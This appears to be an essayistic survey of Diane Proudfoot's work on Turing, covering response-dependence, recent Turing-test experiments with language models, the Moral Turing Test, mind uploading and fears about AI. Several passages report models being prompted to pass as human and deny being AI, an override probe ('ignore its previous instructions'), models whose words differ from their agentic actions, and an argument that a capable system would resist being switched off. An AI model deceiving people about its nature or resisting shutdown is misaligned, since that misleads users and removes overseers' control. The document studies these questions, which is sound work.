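Jerry Fodor, who championed the computational theory of mind, and John Searle, who attacked it, both traced the theory to Turing. Proudfoot tests this attribution against a very weak version of the theory, David Chalmers's "minimal computationalism", which holds that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. If intelligence is response-dependent, no structure is enough by itself. Turing did describe an infant's cortex as an unorganised machine, but Proudfoot reconciles this with response-dependence by saying that "the brain is computational, but not the mind".

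Turing's criterion alone cannot support this conclusion. It gives one sufficient condition for thinking, and the right computational structure might be another. Proudfoot needs the stronger claim that nothing about a machine is enough for thinking without a human response, for which she again relies on the 1948 remark.

### What Turing meant by "emotional"

Because so much depends on that remark, it matters what Turing meant by "emotional". The philosopher Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning his readers against prejudice in judging intelligence. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, likewise thinks the phrase was aimed at people who had already decided that no machine could think.

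Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing’s Three Senses of “Emotional”*, replies that Turing used the word in three ways:

- An emotional *concept* is one that applies to a thing partly because of the observer's response.
- An emotional *objection* to machine intelligence is an irrational one, such as a refusal to admit that humans could have intellectual rivals.
- Emotional *communication* is training by "pleasure" and "pain" signals. In Turing's P-type machine, a pain signal cancels a tentative instruction and a pleasure signal confirms it. Turing did not suppose that the machine felt anything.

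The word "emotional" alone, then, does not show that Turing was talking about prejudice. But distinguishing its three senses does not settle which one he intended in a given sentence, and one passage, which Wheeler (2020) highlights in *Deceptive Appearances*, favours Millican and Gonçalves. Turing first says that "purely emotional" objections need no refutation, then that we cannot wholly ignore them, because the idea of intelligence is "itself emotional rather than mathematical". The word "itself" suggests that he used "emotional" in the same or a similar sense both times. Proudfoot accuses Gonçalves of conflating the two uses, but Turing seems to have linked them himself.

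Millican also suspects that Turing expressed himself carelessly in 1950 and quotes a remark by Turing's friend Robin Gandy that the paper was partly propaganda. Proudfoot has a good answer, which is that the crucial remarks come from the 1948 report Turing wrote for the executive committee of the National Physical Laboratory.

Gonçalves also objects that a response-dependent criterion would be subjective and useless to anyone building a thinking machine. Engineers would aim simply to deceive, and "mechanical parrots" would do well. In *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* Proudfoot replies that a judgement can be objective, in the sense of free from personal bias, even if it concerns something that depends on human minds. She adds that a test can show engineers when they have succeeded without showing them how to succeed, and that they could make it steadily harder by replacing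 a child with an adult as the human player. There is also no reason to expect stock phrases to win an unrestricted game. These points seem right, and they answer the objection that the criterion is useless.

### Society as the judge

Shlomo Danziger's interpretation is close to Proudfoot's. On his reading, Turing thought that a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it as intelligent. Success in the game may lead people to change their attitude, but does not itself make the machine intelligent.

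The two interpretations conflict if a machine does well in the game but most of the public still insists that machines cannot think. Danziger's interpretation implies that the machine is not intelligent, whereas Proudfoot's implies that it is. Proudfoot has the better textual evidence, because Turing called it "absurd" to settle the question by a Gallup poll. She also points out that he expected people to respond to each new achievement by saying that they "wouldn't call it thinking", so he had little reason to hope that the game would persuade them. This second point is weaker, because Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

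### Wheeler's alternative

Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, and asks what kind of response-dependence he had in mind. On what Wheeler calls the transparency model, being red is just looking red to the right observers in the right conditions. On the reference-fixing model, our responses only pick something out, and its underlying nature determines what it is. People first identified water as the wet, colourless, tasteless liquid, but being H₂O is what makes something water. Similarly, fool's gold looks like gold but isn't gold, because its underlying nature is different.

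Proudfoot declines to say whether Turing's account concerned the concept of intelligence or the property, because she thinks the question is anachronistic. Wheeler argues that she is committed to transparency, since she holds that evidence of a machine's inner computation is not evidence of intelligence. He thinks Turing is better off with reference-fixing. On that view, a machine that succeeded in the game would provisionally count as intelligent, and its computational organisation would determine whether it really was.

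Wheeler sees two difficulties for transparency. If an AI expert denies that a successful machine is intelligent, the expert is wrong on this account merely for disagreeing with a novice, which seems a bad reason. The account also looks circular, because it explains intelligence by an interrogator's judgement, and judging already takes intelligence.

Proudfoot does not seem to have published a reply. In her 2020 paper, which appeared immediately before Wheeler's in *Minds and Machines*, she only repeats that the question is anachronistic. In 2022 she deferred her answer to a forthcoming paper, "Intelligence Naturalized, Turing-Style", which does not appear to have come out.

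Proudfoot could answer the charge of circularity from what she has already written. Turing's criterion is not a definition and applies only to computers, so it can assume that human interrogators are intelligent. Experts are a more serious problem because, on Turing's account, someone who understands a machine stops seeing intelligence in it. A physicist who understands wavelengths still sees a ripe tomato as red, and theories of colour give no precedent for excluding observers because they know too much.

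Wheeler's alternative also has problems. If inner organisation ultimately determines whether something is intelligent, success in the game is only fallible evidence of that organisation, and his view is hard to distinguish from Moor's. It also fits badly with Newman's rule against going behind the scenes. Wheeler probably has the more plausible theory of intelligence, and Proudfoot the closer reading of what Turing said about the game.

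### Response and bias

Proudfoot holds that the interrogator's response helps to make a machine intelligent, and also that the game guards against anthropomorphism. These claims are hard to combine, because if the response is part of what makes the machine intelligent, it is not obvious how the response could be mistaken.

The comparison with colour helps up to a point. We discount how a tomato looks under green light, and we can tell that the light is green without first deciding what colour the tomato is. Similarly, we can identify the influence of a friendly face or a warm voice without first deciding whether the machine thinks. So Proudfoot can consistently treat these influences as distortions, and hiding the players removes them.

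She has more trouble with a bias that works through the machine's words. Suppose a machine gives a vague reply about grief and the interrogator reads great understanding into it. To call this a mistake, we need to know that there was no understanding behind the reply, but on a response-dependence account, whether there was depends partly on responses like this one. We can set aside a few such interrogators as untypical, but if nearly all respond this way, then this is how average interrogators respond, and Turing's criterion counts it in the machine's favour.

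This is a problem for anyone who accepts Turing's criterion, but Proudfoot has mostly attributed the criterion to Turing rather than endorsing it herself. She defends it against the charge of subjectivity, and she thinks that developing Turing's ideas could take philosophers beyond "tired old debates". But in her article on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she presents response-dependence as one of three readings and says that "the jury is still out" on whether the imitation game is the test we need. Her 2004 argument about rule-following is also hard to reconcile with the criterion, because anyone who held both views would have to say that a machine that did well in the game but lacked the right history thinks without having any concepts.

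## Language models, moral machines and fears about AI

Researchers have claimed that several machines passed the Turing test, including IBM's quiz-playing Watson, the chatbot Eugene Goostman and ChatGPT-4. In a 2024 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Proudfoot called all these claims moot because no reported test had met the conditions that Turing specified. She then helped to run a test that followed his instructions as closely as possible, and the language model failed it almost completely. A team in San Diego, testing newer models, found that interrogators often identified the machine as the human.

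### Duration, number of games and scoring

Experimenters usually limit the imitation game to five minutes, the time in Turing's 1950 prediction, but Proudfoot points out that he never set a duration for the game itself. He may have wanted interrogators to continue until they felt confident. His 1952 forecast that success would take at least a hundred years supports this reading. If his 1950 prediction had described the standard for passing, he would have doubled his estimate in two years without explanation.

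Turing did not say how many games to play either. The number matters because a few games are weak evidence. A program that fools interrogators half the time in the long run has about a 17 per cent chance of fooling at least seven out of ten.

The main dispute is about scoring. Suppose interrogators correctly identify the computer in 60 games out of 100. Some experimenters allow up to 70 per cent correct identifications, the figure in Turing's prediction, so the computer passes. Others require that interrogators do no better than chance, so it fails. A third standard compares the computer with a man imitating a woman in the party game. The computer passes if interrogators identify the man in at least 60 games out of 100.

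Turing's text supports the third standard, since his question compares the computer's success with the man's. The comparison is also fair, because both are pretending to be something they are not. But this standard requires a second experiment, and its pass mark depends on how skilled the men who take part are.

Some scholars doubt that there is a protocol to follow. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the many variants of the imitation game in Turing's 1950 paper show that it was an illustration within a larger argument. But Turing called the game a criterion, and in 1952 he gave it new rules, including one about who should judge, which suggests he cared how people would play it.

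### The Canterbury experiment

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that Proudfoot helped to run, in which the computer player was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Her other co-author was Christoph Bartneck, who had worked with her on humanlike robots. The paper was first circulated as *The Imitation Game According to Turing* and was revised in August 2026.

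The team analysed 37 games in which the computer imitated a human and 37 in which a man imitated a woman. The 185 participants came from the University of Canterbury, and each played only once. Following Turing's rule against experts, the team kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the computer game. Everyone practised with the chat software before playing. The interrogator sat apart from the hidden players with two laptops, one for each conversation, and could ask questions for as long as they liked. To give a verdict in the computer game, the interrogator put a "COMPUTER" note on one laptop and a "HUMAN" note on the other.

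Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of the 37 games, or 97 per cent. They identified the man in 16 of 37, or 43 per cent, which is statistically no different from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo fooled one interrogator and would have had to fool 21 to match the men.

The computer games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the games with a man and a woman lasted about 24. The length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. However, interrogators made only one mistake in the computer games, so those games provide little evidence about whether length matters.

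The result is decisive only for GPT-4-Turbo with the one prompt the team used in the games. The team instructed the model to be a Canterbury student, to deny being a robot, and to answer in at most two sentences, using formal language but making frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an odd combination.

The design is also less purely Turing's than the paper suggests. The three players and the comparison with a man come from his 1950 version, the rule against experts comes from the 1952 version with a jury, and the experimenters supplied the prompt and the practice session. Somebody has to fill the gaps Turing left, but these choices weaken the complaint that everyone else has departed from his instructions.

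### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, also used three players, but ran the game online with a five-minute limit. Their participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

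The team included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the interrogators. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5.

| Program | Study | Time | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Canterbury | No limit | 3% |
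| GPT-4.5 with persona | San Diego | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | San Diego | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | San Diego | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | San Diego | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | San Diego | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | San Diego | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | San Diego | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | San Diego | 15 minutes | 56% |
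| ELIZA | San Diego | 15 minutes | 17% |

Scoring does not explain the opposite verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo failed by every standard. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed by every standard, even if we borrow the Canterbury men as the comparison, since it fooled interrogators in 73 per cent of games and the men did so in 57 per cent. The choice of standard matters for middling results. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed by the 70 per cent standard, because interrogators identified it only 64 per cent of the time, but it did not reach the level of chance.

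The length of the games probably explains little either. Fifteen minutes is slightly longer than the average computer game at Canterbury, and both models with a persona still passed. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1 fell from 65 per cent in five minutes to 56 per cent in fifteen, and Temtsin and colleagues reasonably ask whether models would do even worse without a limit. But a drop of that size could be chance, and interrogators were still far from the 97 per cent accuracy at Canterbury.

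The model and the prompt matter more. The persona, which Jones and Bergen had chosen after trying five prompts with seven models, doubled GPT-4.5's success. They also gave their models recent news and, for the student games, the current course offerings. GPT-4-Turbo had to convince people from Canterbury that it was a Canterbury student, but its prompt contained no such details.

The interrogators may also have differed in effort. Those in San Diego took ELIZA for the human in almost a quarter of the five-minute games, whereas a far more capable program fooled only one interrogator in 37 at Canterbury. People who come to a laboratory and practise beforehand probably try harder than people who play eight short rounds online. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) recommends a preliminary quiz and bonus payments to keep participants serious. Careless guessing cannot account for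 GPT-4.5's result, though, because guessing moves the figure towards 50 per cent, and GPT-4.5 reached 73.

Jones and Bergen cite the Canterbury experiment as a test of an older model. The 2026 revision of the Canterbury paper describes the San Diego studies in detail, including the longer games, but still calls claims of success premature. It suggests that the Canterbury result may extend to other language models because progress has been incremental. A test of a 2023 model cannot establish that, and the San Diego results are direct evidence against it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) already treats it as settled that current models can pass.

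Proudfoot's 2024 complaint still has some force, since nobody seems to have tested a recent model with unlimited time and the comparison with a man. But with a suitable prompt, language models can pass as human in a 15-minute conversation with ordinary people, so the dispute is now about the details of the protocol.

### What the interrogators looked for

On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, a machine that seems human to average interrogators thereby seems intelligent. The San Diego conversations raise a different difficulty for this reading. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a participant was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

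Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". In 1950 it was natural to expect that a machine clever enough to discuss anything would also be hard to tell from a person. But a model must now hide much of what it knows to pass, so it can seem more human by seeming less intelligent. Under Turing's criterion, a response that may have little to do with intelligence then counts in the machine's favour.

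Trick questions are another problem. Proudfoot's encyclopedia article says that Turing's test disallows the puzzles that computer scientists use to identify chatbots. In San Diego, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the model to ignore its previous instructions, although few of them tried. If the ban covers such tactics, it makes the test easier for the machine. The ban is also hard to reconcile with Turing's willingness in 1952 to discuss a game in which no questions were barred.

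### The Moral Turing Test

Some philosophers have proposed a similar test for moral agency, the capacity to act rightly or wrongly rather than merely cause good or harm. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a Moral Turing Test, in which the conversation is about morality and the machine passes if interrogators cannot tell it from a person. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that a machine that passes a behavioural test of this kind acts morally, though one that fails might do so too.

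Proudfoot replied in the same journal with *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024). In her abstract on PhilArchive, she calls the question timely because autonomous systems can already do harm and people seem willing to take moral advice from language models. But she argues that testing behaviour alone is a poor way to test for intelligence or moral agency. On her reading, Turing never proposed a purely behavioural test, so a moral test of that kind does not follow his.

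Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows why behaviour might not be enough to judge whether someone acts morally. The shopkeeper gives every customer the correct change, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. An honest shopkeeper would do the same, so if acting morally depends on the reason for an action, an observer cannot tell the two apart from their behaviour.

A defender of the behavioural test can reply that behaviour is also all we have to judge other people by. We find out about the selfish shopkeeper by seeing how he behaves when cheating would be profitable. This is a good reply if the test covers a wide range of conduct over a long time. It is much weaker if the test consists of conversation, since a fraudster can talk about honesty as well as anyone. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that what models say in text is sometimes a poor match for what they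 do as agents. Bohn continued to defend the test in a three-page reply, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on most measures of quality. When then asked to pick out the computer's evaluations, they did better than chance, possibly because those evaluations were too good. A machine could therefore fail the original Moral Turing Test by giving better moral answers than people do. Asking which answers are better avoids this problem but still measures only the answers.

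In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) prefer to verify the system's design. They want a machine to represent its norms explicitly, so that engineers can check how it reaches a decision. This would help with the shopkeeper, whose reasons engineers could inspect. It suits language models less well, because training does not produce a readable list of their norms.

### Digital immortality

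Proudfoot has also written about the hope that computers will let people live for ever. *Software Immortals—Science or Faith?* (2012) starts with the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 called human life as we know it "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance" and expected science to transcend it. The modern version of this hope is mind uploading, in which a machine would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it, and the person would supposedly survive as software. In her title, Proudfoot asks whether such expectations belong to science or to religion, and *Heavenly Computation* (2016) discusses what she calls in its subtitle "the New Theology".

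Belief in uploading clearly resembles religion, with software that can move from one computer to another in place of the soul, and restarting it in place of resurrection. This resemblance does not show that the belief is false, since people may have religious motives for believing something true. Whether uploading could work depends on questions about brains and computers that scientists can investigate, such as how much detail a scan must capture.

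Copying is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a scan leaves the original person unharmed and a company uses the scan to run two simulations. All three have an equally good claim to the same memories, but three individuals cannot all be one person. If a simulation isn't you while you are alive, it is hard to see how your death could turn it into you.

The strongest reply comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, someone whose memories and character continue in a copy has what matters, even if the copy is strictly somebody else. Defenders of uploading also imagine replacing a brain one neuron at a time, so that there is no moment when the person obviously dies. Both replies depend on the simulation having a mind. Proudfoot's 2004 argument gives a reason to doubt that it would, because if she is right, concepts and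 reasoning depend on history and social practice as well as on what is in the head.

### Fears about AI

She has written about the opposite prospect, that machines will destroy or enslave us, mainly in two short popular pieces. "Mocking AI Panic" appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2015, seven months after the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". "Alan Turing and evil AI" appeared on Oxford University Press's blog in 2018. The titles suggest that she is sceptical of the alarm and interested in what Turing would have thought of it.

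Turing's own remarks support both amusement and concern. In a 1951 lecture he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. On the radio that year he suggested keeping them in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". His references to a satire and to switching off the power suggest that he was partly joking, but in the same broadcast he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could make us anxious.

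Ridicule works best against the idea of a malicious machine, but the strongest argument for concern does not assume malice. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Turing's remedy of switching the machine off would then fail when people needed it. Proudfoot's two articles predate ChatGPT, so they are not judgments of current systems or of proposals to regulate them.

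Her recent joint work takes seriously the risk that chatbots will deceive people. In their 2026 revision, Temtsin and colleagues warn that the conversational skills that make chatbots useful also suit them to fraud and political manipulation, and that no mature method exists for measuring how well they deceive. They propose using the imitation game as a "red flag" for chatbots that could take advantage of people. This use does not depend on whether the machine thinks. A high score is a clear warning, but a low score is weak evidence of safety, because a better prompt may raise it, as the persona did for GPT-4.5.
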